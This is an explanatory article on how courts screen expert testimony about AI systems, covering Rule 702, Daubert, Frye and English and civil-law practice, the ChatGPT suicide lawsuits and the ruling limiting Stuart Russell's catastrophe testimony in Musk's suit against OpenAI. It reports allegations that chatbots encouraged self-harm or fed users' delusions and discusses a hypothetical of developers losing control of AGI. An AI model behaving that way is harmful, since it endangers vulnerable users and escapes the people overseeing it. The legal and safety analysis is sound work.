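# Expert Witnesses and the Admissibility of Evidence About AI Systems

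## What an expert witness is and how a judge decides whether to hear one

An expert witness is a person whom a judge allows to give opinions in court because of their specialised knowledge. Most witnesses may report only what they saw, heard or did, but an expert, such as a physician, engineer, accountant or computer scientist, may also tell the court what the facts mean. The conditions for allowing expert testimony vary by country and, within the United States, by state.

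The litigation over OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT shows why the conditions matter. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company. OpenAI answered in a court filing that GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. But other plaintiffs allege in complaints from November 2025 that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch on 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to unveil a rival model, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reported that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The allegations in them include inadequate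 safety testing.

Suppose one of these cases goes to trial, and the dispute is about a safety evaluation, a structured test of whether an AI model can or does behave dangerously. The company's witness testifies that the model passed. The families call a third-party evaluator, a person or body outside the developer that tests or audits AI systems. This witness thinks the test was too short and too narrow to catch the failures that matter. Few jurors would know enough to choose between these opinions on their own. A judge must first decide whether the jury should hear either one.

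### Fact and opinion, admissibility and weight

An OpenAI engineer who testifies that the team ran a certain set of prompts over five days and saved the answers is giving fact testimony, because the engineer was there. If the same engineer adds that five days were enough to detect a tendency to encourage self-harm, that is an opinion that a layperson could not form. The drafters of the federal evidence rules borrowed a Tennessee court's distinction, under which lay testimony comes from everyday reasoning and expert testimony comes from reasoning that only specialists master. An experienced lay witness may say that a stain looked like blood, but only an expert may say that bruising around the eyes points to skull trauma.

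The line between expert testimony and a witness's own recollections is harder to hold in practice. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) covered Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, in which Musk's lawyers called the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as an expert, at $5,000 an hour. Musk testified as a party about the founding of the company, but he also told the jury that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. That forecast is much closer to Russell's kind of evidence than to a recollection.

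The party offering a piece of evidence is its proponent, and the party resisting it is the opponent. They may first dispute its admissibility, which is whether the judge lets the jury consider it at all. If the judge admits it, they may then dispute its weight, which is how much it counts with whoever decides the facts.

For years, many American judges confused admissibility with weight. When an opponent complained that an expert had too little data or had applied a method badly, they treated the complaint as a question of weight and left it to the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the body of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal rules, called those rulings "an incorrect application" of the law in its notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The judge must first decide whether the expert has an adequate basis for the testimony. Other complaints do concern weight. If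 an expert has an adequate basis but has not read every study on the subject, the opponent can point that out to the jury, and the judge need not exclude the testimony.

Fox Rothschild's *Expert's Own Admissions Limit His Trial Testimony In DNJ Patent Case* (2026) summarises a recent patent case over a cancer drug in which the judge took the stricter approach. The side offering a medicinal chemist argued that any gaps in his expertise affected only the weight of his testimony. Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves treated them as a matter of admissibility and limited his testimony to medicinal chemistry, even though no jury would hear the case.

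Judges screen experts, even though the other side can cross-examine them, because the committee thought jurors may lack the knowledge to judge a specialist's method and may be unable to tell when a conclusion goes further than the method supports. The second concern is probably more serious for AI, since a juror can follow a description of a test and still miss that it does not support the word "safe". There is also a historical reason. According to *Admissibility of Expert Testimony in All 50 States* (2018), a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer last updated in March 2026, English judges could question witnesses and comment on their credibility to the jury, while American judges could not. American courts therefore put more emphasis on keeping bad experts out.

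Critics object that judges who screen experts strictly take over the jury's job. Insurers and manufacturers lobby for strict screening because they expect it to favour defendants, and plaintiffs' lawyers resist it for the same reason. AI developers are the defendants in the ChatGPT cases, so they also have an incentive to support strict screening. However, when the committee reviewed the case law in 2000, it found that judges rarely rejected expert testimony.

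### Rule 702, element by element

Federal courts decide whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule dates from 1975, but its present form owes most to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court gave trial judges the duty of gatekeeping, or keeping unreliable expert opinion from the jury. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended that duty from scientists to experts of every kind, so it also covers an AI engineer who relies on practical experience.

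Since 1 December 2023, a witness with the right knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give an opinion only if the proponent shows the judge that each of these is more likely than not true:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or a judge sitting alone, to understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
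- (c) reliable principles and methods produced it;
- (d) the opinion stays within what those methods, reliably applied to this case, can support.

The opening words about qualification are broad. The original drafters meant to include physicians and architects, but also bankers and landowners who testify about the value of land. An expert doesn't need a degree, so an evaluator who learned the work on the job can qualify.

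Element (a) is fairly easy to meet. The drafters' test was whether an untrained person could decide the issue intelligently without a specialist's help. Some courts have required that the testimony "appreciably help", which the committee considers too strict. An expert may teach only general principles, such as how developers normally run safety evaluations, and leave the jury to apply them. But the testimony has to fit the dispute. The judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Even excellent testimony on those risks would have done little to show whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises.

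Under element (b), the judge considers whether the expert's opinion rests on enough facts or data. An evaluator who had read only a company's one-page summary of its testing would be much more likely to be excluded than one who had studied the prompts, answers and scoring. The data may include other experts' reliable opinions and, under the neighbouring Rule 703, material that could not itself come into evidence, if specialists in the field would reasonably rely on it. The judge may not exclude an expert for accepting the less convincing version of disputed facts. If the parties disagree about whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week or for months, each side's expert may start from that side's account, and the jury decides which is true.

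Most of the case law concerns element (c). Judges use the Daubert factors (testing, peer review, error rates, controlling standards and general acceptance) to the extent that they suit the field. A witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, because the judge's gatekeeping role requires more than "taking the expert's word for it".

Element (d) changed in 2023. The older text, which Arizona copied into its own rules, required that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods. The new text directs the judge to the opinion itself and how much it claims. Suppose evaluators put 1,000 randomly sampled conversations to a model and see no harmful reply. The standard statistical bound, three divided by the number of trials, allows them to say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. An expert could testify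 to that figure but not that the model is safe, because the same bound allows for up to about 3,000 harmful replies in a million conversations. The committee similarly said that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

The proponent must show all this, whichever side that is. In the ChatGPT dispute, OpenAI would have to do so for its own expert and the families for theirs. "More likely than not" is the ordinary civil standard, and judges were already supposed to apply it before 2023. The committee wrote it into the text because so many judges had not applied it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, recorded that the committee later voted unanimously to seek public comment on putting the same standard into Rule 104(a), which covers the judge's preliminary decisions about evidence in general.

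The proponent has to show that the opinion is reliable, but does not have to show that it is correct. Two experts who contradict each other can both meet this standard, and if they use competing methods that the field accepts, the judge should not decide which method is better. The judge does not have to make any finding if nobody objects. If the opponent objects, a hearing is optional, and judges often decide on the written record.

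### Other ways of screening experts

The older American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court in Washington refused evidence from an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The court held that the principle behind an expert's deduction must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", according to the text of the opinion on Harvard Wiki. A judge using this test defers to the field's view. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer list California, Illinois and New York among the states that still follow Frye, though California's highest court has added that judges should also exclude speculative or unsupported opinions. The test is awkward for a young field because evaluators may not yet agree on much.

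Expert testimony about the same events can be subject to both tests. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after exchanges with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, and his mother's estate is suing in state court there. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to halt the federal case, Legal Newsline reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If both estates hired the same expert, that person could face Rule 702 in federal court and California's version of Frye in state court.

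English civil courts control expert evidence mainly by limiting how much of it they hear. Under the UK Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* of the Civil Procedure Rules, no party may call an expert without the court's permission, and the court must restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. A party asking for permission must estimate the cost and identify the expert's field and the issues the evidence will address. Experts normally give evidence in a written report, and their duty to help the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying them. The judge can order the two sides to share one expert, or order their experts to discuss the issues and write down where they agree and disagree.

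In civil-law systems, such as those of Germany and France, the court usually appoints the expert. The judge frames the questions, the expert reports to the judge, and the parties comment on the report and may object to the person chosen. The parties can also hire their own specialists, but a German court will generally treat a report from a party's specialist as part of that party's argument. Most of the screening happens when the judge picks the expert, so there is less need for a separate ruling on admissibility.

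### Three things that people confuse

Much of the confusion about "AI evidence" comes from using one phrase for three different things.

Evidence about an AI system concerns how a developer built or tested a model, or how the model behaves. The evaluator in the ChatGPT dispute would give this kind of evidence, and Rule 702 applies to it as usual. Chat transcripts also belong here, although a machine wrote part of each one. OpenAI (2025) said that it had given the court the transcripts of Raine's chats under seal because the complaint quoted selectively from them. Neither side needs the jury to believe what the chatbot wrote, because the transcripts matter as a record of what it did.

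A party that offers evidence produced by an AI system wants the jury to believe the output, such as a face-recognition match or a program's finding that two paintings are similar. But nobody can cross-examine the program. Rule 702 plainly covers an expert who relies on such output, but Furman reported that it does not clearly apply when the party offers the output alone, or through a technician who merely "pressed the button". The committee drafted a Rule 707 to cover those cases but has not adopted it.

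An expert's use of AI to prepare an opinion is a different matter, since a human takes the stand and answers for the conclusion. It can arise in cases that have nothing to do with AI. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported on a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create a report. Only a handful of courts have decided how much of an expert's prompting belongs in the record, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

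An expert can testify about one AI system while relying on the output of another. Evaluators often have one AI model grade another's answers because there are too many for people to read. If an expert testifies to the resulting scores, the judge would have to find both the test and the grader reliable.

Evidence about an AI system often concerns how it was made. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, on a given set of chips over a given time. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An opponent would more likely attack the inputs than the multiplication. A specialist outside the company may have to estimate the number of chips, their real speed and the length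 of the run, and under element (b) the proponent must show that those estimates rest on sufficient facts or data.

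## Who is qualified to testify about AI, and how far the opinion may reach

A witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and any one of these can be enough. The judge decides separately for each opinion whether the witness has the expertise to give it.

Deciding whether an expert is qualified can be hard because one sentence in a report may contain several opinions. Suppose an evaluator in the ChatGPT litigation wants to say that OpenAI's testing was too short to catch replies that would endanger a suicidal teenager. Judging whether the testers sampled enough conversations requires knowledge of statistics and test design, while judging whether a given reply would endanger the teenager requires clinical knowledge. An evaluator who has never studied suicide would probably need a psychiatrist to give the clinical opinion.

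The New Jersey patent case shows how strictly a judge can hold experts to their own fields. The judge confined Dana Ferraris to medicinal chemistry after he offered opinions for the side that wanted to sell a generic version of the cancer drug Lynparza. One of the patents concerns treating certain cancers with an agent that blocks a DNA-repair enzyme, and the patent holders complained that Ferraris's reports strayed from chemistry into genetics, cancer biology, clinical trials and cancer treatment. In his deposition (questioning under oath before trial), Ferraris had conceded that he was not an expert in any of those four fields. The judge found his concessions especially persuasive, Fox Rothschild reported. She reasoned that someone who admits to lacking expertise in interpreting clinical trials should not interpret them at trial.

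Ferraris's side reasonably replied that he had worked on drug development from beginning to end, including on a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. Rule 702 accepts experience as well as training, yet the judge relied on Ferraris's admissions that he was not an expert "by training". A modest witness may therefore be barred from giving opinions that a more confident witness with the same background could give. Lawyers will presumably ask AI specialists in depositions whether they are experts in psychology, economics or computer security, and those who honestly say "no" could have part of their testimony excluded.

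An expert's written report also limits what the expert may say in court. In Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft worried that David Schizer, one of Musk's experts, would discuss its dealings with OpenAI. Musk conceded that Schizer's report did not cover them, and the judge barred the subject, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She also stopped Musk's lawyers from asking a Microsoft expert about litigation within his family, which had no bearing on his qualifications.

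### Four witnesses in a field without a licence

A judge deciding whether a physician may give a particular opinion can start with the physician's medical licence, though the licence does not settle the question. Nobody needs a licence to build, test or study AI models, so a judge has to look at what the witness has published, built or tested. Suppose the parties in a ChatGPT case propose four witnesses.

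| Witness | Likely basis for qualifying | Could support | Would probably need someone else for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic computer scientist | Education and research | How models learn, why tests can miss some behaviour, what the field does not yet know | What this developer actually did |
| Developer's engineer | Experience with the system | How the team tested the model and why it chose those tests | What careful developers across the industry do |
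| Third-party evaluator | Skill and experience in testing | Whether a test could have detected a given failure, and what its results support | Whether a failure caused an injury |
| Safety policy researcher | Knowledge of company commitments and published practice | How a company's conduct compares with its own policies and with its rivals' | Whether a test was technically sound, or what the law requires |

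Years of experience are a weaker guide to expertise in AI than in most fields. Chatbots built on large language models have been widely used for only a few years, so a professor with decades in AI may have spent little of that time on them, while a thirty-year-old evaluator may have tested dozens. But an evaluator who said only "I have tested many models and this testing looked thin" would be asking the judge to take their word for it. The opinion would have a much stronger basis if the evaluator could say that tests of similar models usually needed ten times as many conversations before a failure appeared, and had the results to show it.

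The engineer knows the facts best but may have seen only one company's practice. Someone who has worked only at OpenAI can explain OpenAI's methods, but would struggle to say whether other developers would have considered a week of testing adequate. An engineer who has worked for several developers could make that comparison.

The policy researcher is the witness a judge could most easily misjudge. Someone who has read every safety policy the large developers have published has specialised knowledge, even if it comes only from reading, and could help a jury see that a company skipped a step it had promised to take. But the same person may be used to speaking about everything from chip exports to the end of the world, and the judge has to separate the topics the researcher has worked on from those on which they only have a view. Because the judge instructs the jury on the law, the researcher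 may describe industry practice but may not tell jurors that a company was negligent.

None of the four would be an obvious choice to testify about the probability of a catastrophe. An academic may know how models work but not how to estimate the frequency of something that has never happened. This was one difficulty with Stuart Russell's testimony for Musk.

### The ruling on Russell

Russell is an academic who has also worked on AI safety policy. Before trial, OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him under Rules 702 and 403. Rule 403 lets a judge keep out relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. OpenAI's filing described him as a "prominent AI doomer" with "dystopian" views, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*.

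He offered four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Unless people invest in understanding and controlling AI, and make progress at it, the technology carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, despite the risks.
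4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

On 25 March 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first three and excluded the fourth.

She had little trouble with Russell's qualifications. He has studied AI for nearly fifty years and has published widely, including on safety. OpenAI had not disputed his academic credentials at the hearing on 13 March, Local News Matters reported. Its lawyers argued that his opinions were personal views without enough scientific support.

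OpenAI also argued that the opinions did not fit the case, because Russell had not studied OpenAI's own safety practices and the jury had to decide what OpenAI had done. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, and she thought testimony about AI's power and risks related directly to that theory. Jurors who knew nothing about AI might not see why anyone would want a nonprofit to build it, or why competition for profit might conflict with building it safely. Russell could explain that as general background without having seen any OpenAI documents.

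More surprisingly, she wrote that the first two opinions were not unfairly prejudicial, because Musk had started his own for-profit AI company. She did not explain why that mattered, but the most likely explanation is that any alarm the jurors felt about companies racing to build AI would count against Musk as well as OpenAI.

OpenAI challenged the third opinion separately, arguing that it rested on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article. The judge pointed to Russell's long experience, his policy work and his role in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. She cited an appeal ruling in which forty years in an industry was enough to support an expert's testimony. Russell had also cited the huge sums private investors were putting into AI.

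This is the weakest part of the ruling in Russell's favour. Heavy investment shows that companies want to build AGI, but not that they are neglecting safety to do so, and the incentives of companies and governments are usually a subject for economists and political scientists. A judge who applied the New Jersey approach might have asked Russell whether he was an expert in either field. But his policy work matters more here than his computer science, because a specialist who has spent years talking to companies and governments about AI safety probably knows something about their motives that a juror doesn't.

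### Why the judge excluded the fourth opinion

The fourth opinion contained no number, but the report cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. OpenAI said that Russell had taken these estimates from unsourced hearsay and had not analysed them. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true.

At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell an estimated risk of 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years. If the risk were the same each year, the total over the decade would be roughly 10 to 26 per cent. The lawyer said the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors afraid for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers answered that they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk existed. They also confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as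 his own opinion.

That confirmation probably decided the matter. Experts may rely on what others have told them, but they must use it to reach their own conclusion. Gonzalez Rogers cited an appeal ruling that an expert cannot act as a "conduit" for hearsay. If Russell had repeated an industry leader's estimate without endorsing it, OpenAI could not have asked that person how they reached it, and Russell could not have answered on their behalf.

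Russell had already said as much in his deposition on 2 December 2025, when a lawyer asked him whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that he called this the right question. He said the risk ought to be comparable to or lower than the background risk from things like asteroids, and that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from. His comparison to asteroids sets a standard for acceptable risk but does not measure the actual risk.

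The judge's second ground was Rule 403. She held that, to the extent the fourth opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as proof. This reasoning left some doubt about whether Russell could still testify that the risks might be catastrophic without giving a probability, but she granted OpenAI's motion on the fourth opinion as a whole.

### What the jury heard

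Doubt about the scope of the March ruling led to an argument on 30 April, before the jury came in. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo read the ruling as barring only numerical odds. Gonzalez Rogers said that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

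Molo protested that the jury should hear about a danger that many experts around the world took seriously. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), the judge answered, "He can testify to the risks I've found credible." Her wording was imprecise, since the jury decides credibility. But her main reason for limiting the testimony that morning was that the case concerned a charitable trust, and she did not want a dispute about the future of humanity to take it over.

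Russell testified on 4 May. He described risks on a "societal scale", including very high unemployment, the rapid spread of disinformation and powerful tools in the hands of malicious people, Local News Matters reported. He called making AI safe "an unsolved scientific problem". He said the economic value of AGI gave companies an enormous incentive to develop it first, and that a handful of them might end up controlling most of the world's economic activity. With so much at stake, he said, safety might come second. According to AP, he also discussed racial and gender discrimination, and chatbot users whose emotional attachments had led them into psychosis.

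It is hard to see a consistent boundary of expertise in that list. Psychosis is a clinical subject and unemployment an economic one, so a judge who limited Russell to computer science would have had to cut several items. The limit on severity was not entirely consistent either. The judge excluded the extinction scenario, but Russell still told the jury that the winner-take-all contest over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

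On cross-examination, the opposing lawyer made the point Gonzalez Rogers had anticipated in March. He told Russell that Musk's car company, Tesla, was trying to develop AGI and asked whether the same financial incentives would apply to Musk. Russell did not know whether Tesla was, but said that if so, they would. His general opinion about incentives applied to every company racing to develop AGI, so it gave no basis for distinguishing the defendant from the plaintiff.

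The same generality limited how much Russell could help Musk. He was the only expert Musk called on AI technology itself, but his role was to describe the pressure on the whole industry, and he did not assess OpenAI's internal safety policies. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) noted that Musk's lawyers still had to connect this pressure to particular decisions at OpenAI. An expert's opinion can be relevant enough to be admissible and still do little to prove the claim.

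Jurors heard about extinction anyway, from Musk. He testified that AI could cure every disease but "could also kill everyone", and he also brought up the *Terminator* films. Gonzalez Rogers stopped him with "They got it. It's enough," according to SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know That AI* (2026). Some of this testimony was legitimate, because a party may testify about his own motives and Musk's fears helped to explain why he had founded OpenAI. But the result was odd, because the jury heard the most extreme claim in the trial from a party with money at stake, while the one witness who might have explained how uncertain it was could not discuss it.

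The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. Even if an appeal court thought that Gonzalez Rogers had restricted Russell too much, it would be unlikely to order a new trial for that reason, because his testimony about catastrophe had no bearing on whether Musk sued in time.

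### Did the limit keep out speculation or expert opinion?

The case for the limit is strongest for the numerical risk estimates. Musk's own expert did not endorse them and could not say how anyone had derived them, so OpenAI could not test them in court. A figure such as 3 per cent a year also sounds like a measurement, and jurors may trust it more than a plain statement of worry. It would have done little to help them decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk, because those promises did not depend on the size of the risk.

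Molo's best argument was that many specialists think catastrophe is a real possibility. Russell and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Midas Project, a civil society group critical of OpenAI, pointed out that the company's own charter warns of a race to AGI without enough time for safety precautions. So OpenAI was asking the judge to exclude as alarmist a view that its chief executive had publicly endorsed. The founders' fear of catastrophe was also part of the story the jury had to understand.

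This is a good argument for letting the jury hear that the founders and many specialists held the belief, but a weaker one for letting an expert testify that the belief is true. People can agree that a danger deserves priority while disagreeing widely about how likely it is, and a signature on a statement does not show how the signatory reached a view. Even in a state court that followed the older Frye test, the proponent would have to identify a generally accepted method behind the opinion, not just a widely shared worry. Musk could also prove what the founders believed through the founders themselves.

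Gonzalez Rogers was therefore right about the borrowed probabilities. The wider ban she announced on 30 April is harder to defend on grounds of reliability. Russell's fourth opinion was only that risks "could" become catastrophic if neglected. She had already admitted his second opinion, that AI presented "substantial risks". If his fifty years of study supported that opinion, they arguably also supported the claim that some of those risks were very serious. The better justification is that the subject would have taken up time and frightened jurors while helping them little with the questions they had to answer. That judgment is specific to this trial, and a judge in another trial could weigh these factors differently.

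The March ruling also let either side ask for the ban to be reconsidered, outside the jury's hearing, if the other "opens the door". For example, if OpenAI had told the jury that serious people did not worry about catastrophic risk, Musk's lawyers could have asked to bring back Russell's fourth opinion.

### Could a court ever admit a forecast of catastrophe?

In the same ruling, Gonzalez Rogers admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that had no established method behind it. Wazzan attributed 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. He based the range on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk would have received under a 2017 proposal, Musk's stake in his own AI company, xAI, and his non-financial help. OpenAI objected that this was not an accepted method and that Wazzan had picked convenient factors. The judge replied that experts in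 uncertain fields often produce novel hypotheses, and that the jury could consider any cherry-picking when deciding how much weight to give his testimony.

She may have been too generous, given how firmly the rules committee has criticised judges who leave weak methods to the jury. The appeal rulings she quoted on these two points predate the 2023 amendment. But the contrast with Russell suggests that a court need not exclude a forecast simply because it is new or uncertain. Wazzan stood behind his number and explained where it came from, so OpenAI could question him about every step, while nobody in the courtroom could do the same for the extinction estimates.

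An expert who wanted to give a probability of catastrophe would therefore have to do more than adopt one. They could start with a stated model. For example, they might multiply the chance that somebody builds AGI within twenty years, the chance that its developers then lose control of it, and the chance that losing control leads to catastrophe. With values of 50, 20 and 10 per cent, the answer is 1 per cent. This is an improvement, because the opponent could challenge each input separately. But inputs of 80, 50 and 40 per cent would give 16 per cent, and inputs of 20, 5 and 2 per cent would give 0.02 per cent. Unless the expert had data to choose between these sets, the judge could fairly conclude that the answer was still a guess because the inputs were guesses. Wazzan's factors were debatable, but most of them were facts about documents and money.

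A track record would help with some forecasts. An expert who had published probabilities for AI capabilities for years could show how often the events they gave a 20 per cent chance had happened. Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the following year can be checked this way, but a forecast of extinction can't. Even a forecast that a smaller catastrophe has a 1 to 3 per cent chance of happening each year would be hard to check. Ten years without one would have about a 90 per cent chance of happening if the true figure were 1 per cent a year, and about a 74 per cent chance if it were 3 per cent, so a quiet decade would barely favour one estimate over the other. A good record on capabilities is some evidence of careful judgment, but an opponent would rightly say that it does not show skill at forecasting disasters.

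Structured elicitation probably has the best chance. A researcher chooses a panel of specialists by published criteria and asks each the same precisely worded question, such as the probability that AI will kill more than a million people before 2050. The panel members give their reasons, read one another's, and may revise their answers. The researcher then combines the answers by a rule fixed in advance. The researcher can also include questions with known answers to find out which members are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time.

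The researcher could then take the stand and answer for the whole procedure, which would meet the objection that Russell was passing on other people's statements. American courts already admit consumer surveys in trademark cases on a similar footing, through the expert who designed the survey. But a trademark survey aims to find out what consumers think, and what consumers think is usually what the court wants to know. A panel of AI specialists also shows what its members think. If the court wanted to know the actual probability, the proponent would have to show that specialists in this field are good at estimating it, and the track-record problem would return. The most defensible version of the testimony would be "a properly selected panel gave a median estimate of 2 per cent, and its members disagreed by a factor of a hundred", with no claim that 2 per cent was correct. (The figures are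 invented.)

Forecasts that stay closer to observed behaviour would be easier to admit. If evaluators had measured how often a model helped a user plan an attack, an expert could combine that rate with the number of such requests to estimate how many users would get help. The estimate could be badly wrong, but the other side could check both numbers.

A forecast that passed Rule 702 would still have to pass Rule 403, and whether it did would depend on what the trial was about. The probability of extinction had little value as evidence about a broken charitable promise. It would have much more value in a company's challenge to a government order that stopped a training run because the resulting model might be catastrophically dangerous. NTD reported that Gonzalez Rogers said a federal court might one day hold a trial on AI's safety risks. A judge would probably hear a challenge to such an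 order without a jury, so there would be no danger of frightening jurors, and the argument would be almost entirely about where the forecast came from.

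## What makes a method reliable enough for court

Forecasts of AI catastrophe do badly in court because nobody can check how the forecasters reached them. Federal judges decide whether a method can be checked in this way by relying on three Supreme Court decisions: Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), about a pregnancy drug; General Electric v. Joiner (1997), about an electrician's lung cancer; and Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), about a burst tyre.

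### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho

In the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), the families of two boys with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies of people, and none showed that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and their own reanalysis of the published studies. The lower courts refused to consider the reanalysis because nobody had published it or reviewed it, so it could not be generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced the general acceptance test. Judges should instead ask whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid, and the Court suggested five questions to help them:

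- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, for example before publication?
- How often does it give wrong answers, or how often might it?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

A judge may also ask whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations, and whether the expert is being as careful as in ordinary professional work. The rules committee added these questions in its notes to the U.S. Code. General acceptance of a method counts for little if the whole field is unreliable. Agreement among astrologers about their methods, for example, does not help to show that astrology works.

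The new test was supposed to be more liberal than the old one. But when the case went back to the appeals court, the court excluded the families' experts again, and the families still lost.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court qualified its earlier statement that judges should look at an expert's methods and not the conclusions. Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker, developed lung cancer and blamed PCBs, industrial chemicals that had contaminated the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses, and the mice developed a different type of cancer. The Court held that the trial judge could reject the experts' conclusion because there was "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

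An AI evaluator could easily leave the same kind of gap. If evaluators send a chatbot 5,000 single questions about suicide and it answers all of them appropriately, they have good evidence about how it handles single questions. But this is poor evidence about how it would respond to a teenager who talks to it every night for months, unless the evaluators can also show that the model behaves similarly in long conversations.

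In Joiner, the Supreme Court also held that appeals courts must defer to the trial judge to the same degree whether the judge admitted or excluded the expert. As a result, two judges could rule differently on the same AI evaluation, and an appeals court could uphold both rulings.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a manufacturing defect. He claimed he could tell from small differences in tread wear that underinflation had not caused the failure, but he could not tell from the same tread whether the tyre had travelled fewer than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It allowed experts to rely on experience but expected them to show the same rigour in court as specialists in their field show at work. An evaluator who reads a hundred chat transcripts and senses that a model is hiding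 something should expect to be asked how often they have been right about this before, and how anyone knows.

### What the 2023 amendment was meant to correct

Lawyers who wanted experts admitted under Daubert quoted the Court's remark that cross-examination is the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence, while those who wanted them excluded cited a footnote that required proof by the ordinary civil standard. The rules committee's reporter, who helped draft the 2023 amendment, describes this in Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024).

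According to the reporter, many judges were in effect applying the wrong standard. For some preliminary questions, a judge only has to ask whether a reasonable jury could find that a fact is true, but Rule 702 requires the judge to find that the method is reliable. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an evaluator tested enough conversations, but accepts that a reasonable juror could find the number sufficient. The judge would let the evaluator testify under the looser standard but not under Rule 702.

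An expert can often change the result of a computer analysis by changing its parameters. JD Supra's *New Amendment Reiterates and Reinforces the Existing Standard for Admissibility of Expert* gives the example of *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, in which an opponent attacked the parameters an expert had used in a computer simulation of fluid flow. The appeals court refused to exclude the testimony. Since the amendment, the judge has to be satisfied that the parameters were reasonable before the jury sees the results.

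The amendment was also meant to curb exaggeration by experts. In 2016 Eric Lander, co-chair of a review of forensic science by the president's scientific advisers, asked the committee's reporter whether the committee could write standards for forensic testimony into its notes. The reporter explained that notes can only accompany a change to a rule, so Lander asked whether they could "change a comma". The reporter later collected cases and found that forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases.

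The Justice Department, which employs many forensic experts, opposed a draft that would have banned overstatement outright. Other members worried that lawyers would argue over minor wording. The committee settled for the milder limit now in element (d). It also wrote in its note that judges should, where possible, get an estimate of the method's error rate.

### How the Ninth Circuit reads the amendment

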